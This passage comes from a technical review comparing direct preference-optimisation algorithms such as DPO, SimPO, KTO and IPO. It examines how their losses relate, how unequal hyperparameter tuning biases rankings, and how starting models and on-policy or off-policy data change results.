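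Shifting both log-ratios by the same amount changes KTO's loss but not the margin losses. If each log-ratio falls by 20, to −15 and −22, and everything else stays the same, the raw margin is still 7 and DPO's loss is still 0.40. KTO's loss on the chosen response rises from 0.40 to 0.83, and its loss on the rejected one falls from 0.43 to 0.09.

### The seven components in *RainbowPO*

Zhao and colleagues sorted ten published algorithms and their own by seven components. Length normalisation and the link function are defined above. Home advantage is an amount subtracted from the margin inside the link function, like SimPO's $\gamma$. The name comes from sports versions of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the visiting team starts with a fixed handicap. The reference policy can be the SFT model or a mixture, or it can be omitted. Contextual scaling multiplies the margin by a factor that varies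 between prompts or pairs. Rejection sampling selects training responses to resemble the optimal policy's output, and SFT loss is an added imitation term.

| Algorithm | Length norm. | Link function | Home advantage | Reference policy | Contextual scaling | Rejection sampling | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | Logistic | No | SFT | No | No | No |
| SLiC | No | Hinge | No | SFT | No | No | Yes |
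| IPO | No | Square | No | SFT | No | No | No |
| CPO | No | Logistic | No | None | No | No | Yes |
| RSO | No | Logistic or hinge | No | SFT | No | Yes | No |
| ODPO | No | Logistic | Yes | SFT | No | No | No |
| ORPO | Yes | Logistic | No | None | Implicit | No | Yes |
| WPO | No | Logistic | No | SFT | Yes | No | No |
| MallowsPO | No | Logistic | No | SFT | Yes | No | No |
| SimPO | Yes | Logistic | Yes | None | No | No | No |
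| RainbowPO | Yes | Logistic | No | Mixed | Yes | No | No |

Several of the less familiar rows are DPO with a single change. ODPO (DPO with an offset) subtracts a margin that grows with the difference in quality between the two responses. MallowsPO multiplies $\beta\rho$ by a factor $\phi(x)$, which is larger when the reference policy's next-token predictions are more certain. RSO (rejection sampling optimisation) keeps an existing loss and changes how developers collect the pairs, so one of the seven components is a property of the data. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) makes two changes to DPO, dropping the reference policy and adding imitation, so its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\ell_w - \beta\ell_l) - \lambda\ell_w$.

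The classification shows gaps in the literature. For example, length normalisation and a reference policy appear in different algorithms, but no earlier row combines them. Some entries hide differences between algorithms. DPO and SLiC share the entry "SFT" for the reference policy, although DPO scores every response relative to that policy and SLiC is only trained to imitate text generated by it. The text of *RainbowPO* lists SLiC, IPO, ORPO and SimPO as having a home-advantage term, but the table shows one only for ODPO and SimPO. IPO's target and SLiC's $\delta$ do count as margins under a broad definition. KTO has no row, and most of the columns would not apply to it because they presuppose a margin.

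Anyone who copies a loss from a summary table should check it against the original paper. In Meng and colleagues' table, KTO's term for rejected responses has a plus sign, which taken literally would reward those responses; Zhao and colleagues give the correct minus sign. For R-DPO, a variant meant to stop models from writing ever longer answers, Meng and colleagues add $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the scaled margin, while Zhao and colleagues subtract it. Adding the term weakens the push on pairs whose chosen response is longer, whereas subtracting it strengthens that push and would encourage longer answers.

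### From algebra to performance

DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, and Tang and colleagues proved a similar result for every link function $f$. Minimising $f(\beta\rho)$ gives the policy that RLHF would reach with a reward model trained on the loss $f$. The shared optimum is therefore no reason to prefer DPO over the rest of the family, though it is sometimes cited as one. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the different link functions achieved similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference policy, provided that each had its own $\beta$.

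*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for unification. It classifies preference learning methods along three axes: the preference model, the form of regularisation, and whether the data are collected during training or beforehand. It calls this taxonomy predictive, in that particular combinations of choices lead to particular failures. The third axis is a valuable addition because the loss formula doesn't show where the responses came from. The paper cites a theoretical result that methods like DPO need training data covering the responses of every possible policy, while reinforcement learning on fresh samples needs coverage only of the best policy.

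Raheja and Pochhi's unification is looser than they present it. Their general objective, which they call ΨPO, applies a function to the margin, so it is GPO; in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' ΨPO, the function applies to preference probabilities. Raheja and Pochhi also describe KTO, SimPO and ORPO as special cases, but their supporting theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC, and KTO cannot be written as a function of the margin. They list SimPO's target margin as its form of regularisation, although a larger $\gamma$ strengthens the push on every pair. Meng and colleagues instead attribute SimPO's small drift from the SFT model to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models.

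Raheja and Pochhi's predictions are also unclear. They attribute mode collapse, in which a model loses the variety of its output, to KL penalties that are too strong. They later present a theorem in which the policy collapses onto a single response because there is no KL penalty. Both might happen under different conditions, but a taxonomy that allows for either can't be used to predict which will occur in a given training run.

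Algebra alone shows that APO-Zero and KTO with a zero reference point are the same loss on paired data, so any difference between them in an experiment must come from the implementation or from chance. It also identifies pairs on which two algorithms will push the model in opposite directions. It cannot show how many such pairs a dataset contains, how the push on one pair affects the model's answers to other prompts, or whether a judge would notice. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained 20 variants on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than DPO. In a smaller comparison, the ranking changed with model size, although the formulas stayed the same.

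Writing the losses in one notation shows that giving every algorithm the same $\beta$ does not compare them under equal conditions. A parameter value of 0.1 sets a target of 5 in one version of IPO and 10 in another, and SimPO's usual $\beta$ is about twenty times DPO's because it multiplies an average over tokens.

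## Hyperparameters and unequal tuning

Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training starts. The most important ones in direct alignment include β and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. Algorithms respond to these settings differently, so a ranking of algorithms also reflects how well each one was tuned.

### Why the same β is a different setting

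β multiplies a sum over tokens in DPO but an average over tokens in SimPO and length-normalised DPO. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token in a 200-token response by 0.05. The summed log-ratio is 10, so DPO with β = 0.1 gives the response a reward of 1. Length-normalised DPO with the same β gives it a reward of 0.005, and would need β = 20 to match.

A β applied to the average token log-probability has the same effect as $\beta/|y|$ applied to the sum, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. On a 200-token response, SimPO's usual β of 2 therefore acts like 0.01, a tenth of DPO's usual value. It acts like 0.04 on a 50-token response and 0.004 on a 500-token response, so no single conversion factor works for a dataset of mixed lengths.

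β mainly controls how quickly the gradient from a pair shrinks as its margin grows, because it sits inside the loss curve. Its effect on the overall scale of the loss matters less, since most researchers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses β's effect in SimPO. Leaving γ aside, if a pair's chosen response leads by 0.5 in average log-probability, the gradient with respect to that lead has size 0.38 at β = 5 and 0.07 at β = 10. If the chosen response trails by 0.5 instead, the sizes are 4.6 and 9.9. Doubling β therefore roughly doubles the gradient for the badly ordered pair and cuts it by about four-fifths for the well-ordered one.

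The best value of β depends on the data. Fan and colleagues cite results from β-DPO, a variant that adjusts β during training. On pairs with a small reward gap between the two responses, DPO's win rate fell from 43% to 33% as β rose from 0.1 to 0.5. On pairs with a large gap, the win rate rose from 7% to 31%. A comparison that fixed β at 0.1 could therefore make DPO look good or very poor, depending on whether the dataset contained mostly small-gap or large-gap pairs.

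Their own test of γ is harder to interpret. They trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO and lowered γ from 6 to 1, which raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on low-gap data but left it between 30% and 32% on high-gap data. They attribute the difference to the data, but they also used β = 2 for the low-gap pairs and β = 10 for the others. SimPO's target for the lead in average log-probability is γ/β, so with γ = 6 the target was 3 for the low-gap pairs and 0.6 for the others. A lead of 3 means that the chosen response's typical token is 20 times as probable as the rejected one's, which may be enough to explain the 3.2% win rate.

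Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* that β only rescales the gradient, while γ determines where training settles. Their gradient formula contradicts this, because β also appears inside the sigmoid. DPO is also a counterexample, since doubling β halves its optimal raw margin.

Published values for SimPO's β run from 1 to 18. Two of the four settings that Meng and colleagues selected use γ values (0.3 and 1.6) outside their own recommended range, and they report in a footnote that β = 10 worked better in some set-ups, such as the Llama-3 chat model. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, gives a default of 2.0 and calls the parameter equivalent to DPO's, which is right about its place in the formula but misleading about its size. *Dr. SoW* (2024), a paper on cheaper preference labels,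 reports a search between 10 and 18. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) recommend 1.0 to 1.5 and suggest that their training responses differed in length from those in the original SimPO experiments. If theirs were shorter, the conversion above predicts a lower β.

| Algorithm | What β does | Published values |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Scales a summed log-ratio | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries (Rafailov and colleagues); 0.05 (Ahrabian and colleagues); searched from 0.01 to 0.1 (Liao and colleagues) |
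| KTO | Scales a summed log-ratio around a reference point | Searched from 0.01 to 0.1 (Liao and colleagues) |
| CPO | Scales a summed log-probability | Searched from 0.01 to 0.1 (Liao and colleagues) |
| IPO | Sets the target margin, $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ | Searched from 0.01 to 1.0, which gives targets from 50 down to 0.5 (Liao and colleagues) |
| Length-normalised DPO | Scales an average log-ratio | 1.0 to 2.0 (Ahrabian and colleagues) |
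| SimPO | Scales an average log-probability | 2.0 to 2.5 (Meng and colleagues); 1.0 to 1.5 (Ahrabian and colleagues); searched from 2 to 8 (Liao and colleagues) and from 10 to 18 (*Dr. SoW*) |

SLiC, ORPO and ASFT have no β in their original form, although Gorbatovski and colleagues added one to ORPO and ASFT.

### Three rules for choosing settings

Since identical hyperparameter values don't give identical conditions, researchers could instead run each algorithm at its published defaults. This takes a single run per algorithm and shows what a user would get without tuning. But it favours algorithms whose defaults come from a model and dataset similar to those in the comparison. A new variant usually has this advantage in its own paper because its inventors chose its settings on the models they report, whereas DPO's β of 0.1 dates from experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia.

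Another approach is to give every algorithm an equal search budget, measured in runs or computing time. This favours algorithms with few hyperparameters. For DPO, sixteen runs cover every combination of four learning rates and four values of β, but SimPO also has γ, so sixteen runs allow only two or three values of each. Researchers must also choose the range to search, and an equal budget doesn't help an algorithm whose good settings lie outside that range.

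The most common rule is to report the best result found for each algorithm. This prevents a bad default from hurting an algorithm's result, but it favours whichever algorithm had the most runs. It also favours algorithms that do very well at a few settings and badly elsewhere. Ahrabian and colleagues describe inventors as commonly applying this rule only to their new method, comparing its best version after a grid search with a baseline at fixed settings.

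### How far good settings transfer

Published defaults are a fair basis for comparison only if good settings carry over to new models and data. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) tested this for DPO in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, using about 11,800 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips.

They trained five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Each model went through SFT and then DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct, an open collection of training data. All eight models shared a grid of nine configurations, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. For the Qwen3 models, they extended the grid towards promising learning rates, for a total of 10 to 18 configurations per model.

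The evaluation used eleven benchmarks. Seven were static tests with fixed answers or automatic checks, such as GSM8K and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage. The other four were chat benchmarks: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating computed from wins and losses against a pool of other models. Two LLM judges, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, scored the chat responses separately.

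On the 4B model, the best and worst DPO configurations in a four-by-four grid differed by about 295 Elo points, which gives the best an 84.5% chance of beating the worst in a comparison. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, or a 73.3% chance of winning, and the worst configurations finished below the SFT model. A researcher who compared a well-tuned variant with a badly tuned DPO could find a large gap even if the two loss functions were equally good.

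The table shows the best configuration (learning rate, then β) for each Qwen3 model on each of the two groups of benchmarks. The last column shows the normalised regret from training on UltraFeedback with the configuration from the shared grid that had the best overall score on Dolci. Normalised regret is 0 for the best configuration in a grid and 1 for the worst.

| Model | Best on chat benchmarks | Best on static benchmarks | Regret on UltraFeedback |
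|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 4B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 8B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 1.00 |

The best learning rate for chat was 20 times higher for the smallest model than for the three largest. Many of the best values, including every β of 0.01, are at the edge of the search grid, so the true optima may lie outside it.

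Mahadik and colleagues compared whole rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. On the chat benchmarks, the nine shared configurations ranked similarly within two groups of model sizes: 0.6B and 1.7B (0.70), and 4B, 8B and 14B (0.48 to 0.82). Every correlation between the two groups was negative. Configurations did not always transfer better to models closer in size. The configuration with the best overall score at 0.6B and 1.7B was almost the worst of the nine at 4B, with a regret of 0.997, but its regret at 8B was only 0.287. Transfer between model families was also unreliable. Overall rankings for Qwen3 and Llama were positively correlated for the smallest pair of models (0.67) but negatively correlated for the two larger pairs (−0.67 and −0.40).

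Changing the data had an even stronger effect on the large models. At 8B and 14B, the shared configuration that did best on Dolci did worst on UltraFeedback, and vice versa. The highest learning rate in the shared grid did best on UltraFeedback at every size. Training length may partly explain the difference, since the UltraFeedback runs had 469 updates and the Dolci runs 2,031, and a shorter run may need larger steps.

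### Choosing a configuration without training everything

Mahadik and colleagues found that picking the configuration with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs, the tuning method that takes the least compute, works badly. Across the Qwen3 models, the configuration with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones, and at 0.6B it was the worst of all for chat. This is partly because the DPO loss contains β, so the same model has a different loss under a different β. But even among configurations with equal β, the correlation between loss and overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 depending on model size. The share of training pairs that the model ordered correctly, which β does not rescale, was an excellent guide at 0.6B and 1.7B but a poor one for the larger models.

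Benchmarks are a better guide, but they have to match the goal. Across the Qwen3 models, the chat benchmarks mostly ranked configurations alike, with average pairwise correlations from 0.47 to 0.84. For static benchmarks, the averages ranged from −0.10 to 0.27. Some disagreement is natural because the static benchmarks test different abilities, and it doesn't make any of them invalid. But a researcher who tunes on one ability and reports another may pick a bad configuration. At 8B, the best learning rate for the static benchmarks as a group was ten times the best one for chat.

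Chat benchmarks may also agree partly because they share biases. The two judges' combined rankings correlated at 0.90 or more for every Qwen3 model except the smallest. For that model the correlation was −0.27, possibly because its responses were too similar to tell apart. Averaging chat benchmarks can also hide disagreement between them. For the 8B Llama model, AlpacaEval 2 ranked the configurations in roughly the opposite order to the other three benchmarks.

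Partial training runs were much more useful than validation loss. After 600 updates, about 30% of a run, the ranking of configurations on all eleven benchmarks correlated with the final ranking at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. At 4B, the leading configuration at that point also finished first. Partial Llama runs were useful even earlier. After 20% of training, the leading configuration was the final winner for two of the three models and had a regret of 0.145 for the third.

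Stopping weak candidates early reduces the compute needed for an equal search. A search over 16 configurations that stops all but the best four at 30% of training uses the compute of $12 \times 0.3 + 4 = 7.6$ full runs instead of 16. However, the early ranking doesn't always match the final one. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7B model's chat ranking at step 96 had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, compared with 0.72 at step 144.

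Mahadik and colleagues also simulated five search methods on models fitted to their results. When each of two workers had time for about eight full runs in sequence, methods that learn from earlier trials generally beat random search. When each worker had time for only one run, no method had a detectable advantage.

Each configuration was trained with a single seed, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences between configurations. The experiments tested only DPO. Partial runs may be less fair for comparing algorithms than for comparing DPO configurations, because an algorithm that improves slowly at first could still finish ahead.

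### How a longer search can create a winner

Reporting the best result found introduces a bias even when researchers run every experiment correctly. Suppose that all settings of two algorithms are equally good, and that chance gives each run's score a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of several runs will then usually lie above the true average, and the more runs there are, the higher it tends to be. For independent, normally distributed scores, the expected excess is:

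| Number of runs | Expected excess of the best score, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 3.3 |
| 24 | 3.9 |
| 48 | 4.5 |

If a new method is identical to the baseline, but its inventor tries 24 settings of the new method and only 4 of the baseline, the new method will appear about 1.8 points better on average. Each of the 28 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method comes out ahead 86% of the time (24 in 28).

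Meng and colleagues, who introduced SimPO, tuned their baselines with unusual care. They first tried three batch sizes and one to three epochs, and found that a batch of 128 pairs and one epoch generally worked best for all methods. They then searched the same four learning rates for each algorithm, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. But SimPO had four times as many method-specific settings as DPO, so a full grid would have taken 48 runs for SimPO and 12 for DPO.

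With 2 points of noise, that imbalance gives SimPO an advantage of about 1.2 points. Its lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate was between 3.8 and 6.4 points in the four main set-ups, so selection from noise alone probably doesn't explain it. But real settings differ in quality, so a larger search can also find one that is actually better, and a finer search might have done this for DPO. SimPO may also have had room to improve, because each of the four learning rates was best for it in one set-up, including the lowest and highest.

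The same arithmetic applies to the 295-point spread in DPO's Elo ratings. If all 16 configurations were equally good, noise alone would separate the best and worst scores by about 3.5 standard deviations on average. The noise would need a standard deviation of roughly 84 Elo points to produce the whole spread, so much of the spread probably reflects real differences between the configurations.

Later papers often rely on an earlier paper's hyperparameter search. Liao and colleagues introduced RMiPO, which adjusts SimPO's margin separately for each preference pair, and wrote that they had extensively tuned every baseline. They list 3 values of β for DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. Yet all 72 scores they report for DPO, SLiC, IPO, KTO, CPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench are identical to those Meng and colleagues published in 2024. Retraining would almost certainly have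 changed some of them, so the new paper appears to reuse the old results.

Liao and colleagues also present RMiPO as needing no manual tuning. It keeps β at 2.0 and lets γ vary between 0.3 and 1.6. These limits match the smallest and largest values of γ that Meng and colleagues had selected in an earlier search for SimPO on the same four models, though RMiPO may well adapt γ usefully within them.

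Reused baselines matter more because different laboratories can obtain different scores for the same method. For the Mistral chat model trained on Meng and colleagues' preference data, Fan and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 20.3% for DPO and 22.3% for IPO. The original figures were 26.8% for DPO and 20.3% for IPO. A new variant that scored 25% would beat Fan and colleagues' DPO baseline but not the original one.

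A simple remedy is to retrain each algorithm's selected configuration with new seeds and report only the new scores. The luck that helped a configuration win the search doesn't carry over to the new runs, although an algorithm with a larger search still benefits from any better settings it found.

### Peak and typical performance

The algorithm that scores best after a thorough search may not be the one most likely to do well after a few tries. Suppose algorithm A has ten settings, of which one scores 30 and the rest score 10, while algorithm B scores 20 at all ten. A wins if every setting is tried. But a user who tries $k$ of A's settings at random finds the good one with probability $k/10$, so the expected best score is $10 + 2k$. B is therefore the better choice for anyone who can try fewer than five settings.

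Ahrabian and colleagues studied both questions for DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO. They trained Phi-3 Medium (14 billion parameters) on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, then tested it on prompts from HH and scored the responses with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They searched learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵, one or three epochs, and five values of β for DPO (0.01 to 0.5), six for length-normalised DPO (1.0 to 3.5), and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. The experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU-hours.

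The three algorithms performed similarly at their best settings. The trained model's response scored higher than the SFT model's on 60.7% of prompts for DPO, about 62% for length-normalised DPO and about 64% for SimPO. In a direct comparison, SimPO's best model beat DPO's on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. SimPO's larger hyperparameter search may explain part of this small lead.

Ahrabian and colleagues found larger differences between the algorithms when they compared models at the 75th percentile of each algorithm's results instead of the best models. DPO's share of wins against SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3%. Many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model. Lower values of β gave DPO higher scores but also made its results vary more, and 0.05 was the best compromise. SimPO and length-normalised DPO both performed better on average across the grid than standard DPO, and the researchers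 recommended SimPO as a starting point for users with little computing time.

This is evidence that SimPO works well without careful tuning on one model and one kind of data, but typical performance depends on which settings are tested. DPO's grid covered a fiftyfold range of β, whereas SimPO's covered a 2.5-fold range of β and a roughly threefold range of γ. Ahrabian and colleagues widened each range until results levelled off or became very erratic. That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't make the ranges equally difficult for the two algorithms. Dropping DPO's two largest β values, 0.3 and 0.5, would probably raise its average score without changing the algorithm.

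## Starting models and preference data

Two teams can tune the same algorithms equally well and still rank them differently. Each team chooses a starting model, a set of responses for it to learn from, and a person or model to judge those responses, and any of these choices can favour one algorithm over another.

### Base, SFT and instruction-tuned starting models

Preference training can start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, or from an SFT model. It can also start from an instruction-tuned model, which its developer has already trained to act as an assistant. The starting model is usually also the reference policy.

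*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024; presented at an ACL student workshop in 2025) compared all three starting points. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs and tested the resulting models on 13 benchmarks. The SFT model was trained on UltraChat. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

| Preference training | From the SFT model | From the base model | From the instruction-tuned model |
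|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT on UltraChat only) | 26.8 | 26.8 | 37.7 |
| DPO | 30.6 | 36.0 | 33.6 |
| IPO | 31.3 | 19.9 | 38.1 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 42.2 | 38.3 |
| CPO | 27.9 | 34.2 | 38.5 |

IPO falls from second place to last when the SFT stage is missing. CPO ranks last when training starts from the SFT model and first when it starts from the instruction-tuned model, though the top three scores from the instruction-tuned model are within half a point, so their order could easily be due to chance. DPO's deficit of more than four points with that starting model is less likely to be due to chance.

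When training skips SFT and starts from the base model, the ranking of the algorithms also depends on the task. On MT-Bench, the conversation benchmark, DPO and IPO scored below the SFT model, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. CPO therefore ranked above DPO for conversation, although it ranked below DPO for mathematics.

Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO consistently beat the other methods from all three starting points, but in their tables for the instruction-tuned model, CPO led on GSM8K, IPO on MT-Bench, and DPO on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A misprint also makes DPO look worse than it was. The paper lists DPO's average on seven reasoning tests, starting from the SFT model, as 65.64, below the SFT model's own 66.09. The seven scores actually average 68.29, second only to KTO's 68.83.

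The paper also reports that preference training greatly improves truthfulness when it starts from an instruction-tuned model. IPO and KTO both scored 67.0% on TruthfulQA, against 49.5% for the baseline. But that baseline is the instruction-tuned model after further SFT on UltraChat, and the paper gives no score for the model as released. The gap may therefore exist because preference training raised truthfulness or because the extra SFT lowered it.

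The experiment tests one model size, with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for every algorithm and starting point. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate for KTO two to ten times as high as DPO's. They also recommend a β below 0.1 when the model has already trained on the same data, and between 0.1 and 0.5 when it is already strong. KTO may therefore have led despite a poor learning rate, and the fixed β suited some starting points better than others. The fixed settings may also explain why all four algorithms did best on MT-Bench with only 1,000 to 10,000 pairs. With batches of eight, training on the full dataset took nearly 8,000 updates, for which a lower learning rate might have worked better.

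Skipping SFT also favoured KTO over DPO in Ethayarajh and colleagues' experiments. Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT and then KTO. With DPO alone, responses became much longer, and the models rambled and invented whole conversations. Among the smaller Pythia models, there was no significant difference between KTO alone and DPO alone.

SFT models also differ in the data used to train them. Saeidi and colleagues ran SFT on a separate dataset, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues used some of the chosen responses from the preference data. In the latter setup, preference training added almost nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that the gains would have been larger if the SFT and preference data had been less alike.

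Feng and Yang (2026) tested an extreme case of this overlap in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to detect paraphrases, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong label as the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.9% with SFT alone, 89.5% with DPO alone and 90.1% with SFT followed by DPO, from one run each. The scores were close because the two stages taught nearly the same thing. As printed, their DPO loss has no reference policy, which makes it CPO without the imitation term.

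### The contributions of data and algorithm

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn to measure how much each contributes to preference training. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, an SFT version of Llama 2. It scored 56.8 on their main measure, an average over six kinds of ability, including reasoning, coding and safety.

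| What changed | Comparison | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data for DPO | Worst and best of 14 datasets | 51.5 and 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO and PPO, both on UltraFeedback | 61.0 and 62.2 |
| Reward model for PPO | 13 and 70 billion parameters | 62.2 and 62.8 |
| Prompts for PPO | UltraFeedback, and a mixture with more mathematics and code | 62.8 and 62.4 |

Across five datasets, PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average. The larger reward model mostly helped with mathematics, raising GSM8K accuracy from 53% to 58%. Better-targeted prompts helped only when the goal was narrow. Training PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set with a large reward model raised accuracy to 62%, from the SFT model's 46%. Ivison and colleagues concluded that data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts.

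The size of the data effect depends on which datasets are included. The two lowest scores came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models, mainly because training on those votes made the model much less safe. Without those two scores, the range shrinks from 9.5 points to 4.8. That is still several times the difference between DPO and PPO, so for this model the data still matters more than the choice between those two algorithms. But a researcher choosing between two good datasets can expect to gain less than the full 9.5 points.

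Ivison and colleagues left out the DPO variants because earlier comparisons, including Saeidi and colleagues', had found that they performed similarly. That is a fair summary of most of Saeidi and colleagues' benchmarks but not of GSM8K, where KTO beat IPO by 22 points when training started from the base model.

The comparison of DPO with PPO also varied both the algorithm and the source of the responses. PPO learned from responses that the model wrote during training, whereas DPO learned from a fixed dataset that mostly came from other models or people. PPO's lead could therefore come from the algorithm, the responses, or both.

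### Responses from other models or from the model itself

On-policy data consists of responses generated by the model in training or a close copy of it. Off-policy data comes from any other source. On-policy pairs contain mistakes the model actually makes, but if the model is weak, even its better responses may be poor examples. Meng and colleagues' set-ups could not separate the effect of the data source from that of the starting model, because the SFT models were trained on UltraFeedback's responses and the chat models on responses they had generated themselves.

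*SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) kept the algorithm (DPO), the prompts and the labeller fixed and changed only the source of the responses. The overall difference was small. On AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 27.9% with UltraFeedback's responses and 27.3% with its own (on-policy) responses. The corresponding scores for an SFT model from the Tulu 3 project were 14.2% and 15.2%. The differences were larger on individual tasks. On-policy data raised the instruction-tuned model's win rate by 5.7 points on mathematics prompts and 7.0 on coding, but lowered it by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on recommendations.

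The control was slightly imperfect because the quality gap between responses may have differed between the two kinds of pair. On-policy pairs combined the highest- and lowest-scoring of several samples, while UltraFeedback supplied two responses per prompt. Li and Khashabi also found that an equal mixture of both sources beat either one. Their headline gain of 6.03 points matches the average for the Tulu model alone. The same calculation gives 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

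Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found much larger differences, in opposite directions for different models. They used PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, to relabel UltraFeedback and to label the on-policy pairs. They trained three of their five models with both DPO and SLiC, so the ranking of the two algorithms can be compared across data sources. The table shows length-controlled win rates after one round of training.

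| Starting model and its score | Responses | DPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 24.6 | Off-policy | 27.7 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 24.6 | On-policy | 34.0 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT, 8.1 | Off-policy | 20.8 | 17.7 |
| Mistral 7B after SFT, 8.1 | On-policy | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| Phi-2, 5.8 | Off-policy | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Phi-2, 5.8 | On-policy | 4.2 | 5.3 |

For Llama-3, SLiC scored higher than DPO on off-policy data and lower on on-policy data. For Mistral, the order was reversed. Two of these four differences are below 2 points and may be noise, so the table is weak evidence for any particular ranking. It does show that neither algorithm's advantage carried over reliably from one data source to the other. The gap was far bigger when Llama-3 trained first on off-policy pairs and then, in a second round, on its own responses. DPO reached 40.6%, while SLiC fell to 12.7%,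 about half the untrained model's score.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, a model doesn't yet write many good responses and gains more from varied outside examples. In the second, it gains more from high-quality responses, including its own. Mistral appeared to move from the first stage to the second. After a round of off-policy training, on-policy data added 12.5 points, while more off-policy data added only 3.0.

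They also propose a quick test for choosing the training data. The labeller compares the model's responses with the off-policy ones, and the source that wins more often is used for training. Across Llama-3, Mistral and Phi-2, each at three points in DPO training, the test picked the better source in eight of nine cases.

Results from other laboratories fit the idea that the starting model matters. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that an SFT version of Mistral learned more from the responses of the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B than from its own, while the instruction-tuned Llama-3 and Gemma-2 learned more from their own. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), every method did better with on-policy data. Losses without a reference policy were unstable with off-policy data and often made the model worse, so a comparison using only off-policy data would disadvantage them.

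### Offline and online versions of DPO

Li and Khashabi's on-policy pairs all came from the starting model. As training changes the model, those responses become less typical of what it produces. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps to keep the responses up to date.

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a copy of the model wrote the responses. The copy never changed in offline DPO, was updated at intervals in semi-online DPO, and was updated after every training step in online DPO. For conversation, a reward model ranked the responses, and the best and worst formed a pair. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. The experiments also included GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for the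 same prompt.

| Training | Updates to the copy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 81.6 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 83.1 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | Every step | 75.2 | 58.1 |

The two columns of scores come from separate training runs. In conversation, training on fresh responses raised DPO's score by 30 points, almost four times the difference between online DPO and GRPO. In mathematics, the gain was 5 points, and online DPO and GRPO were practically equal. Updating the copy every ten steps gave most of the improvement.

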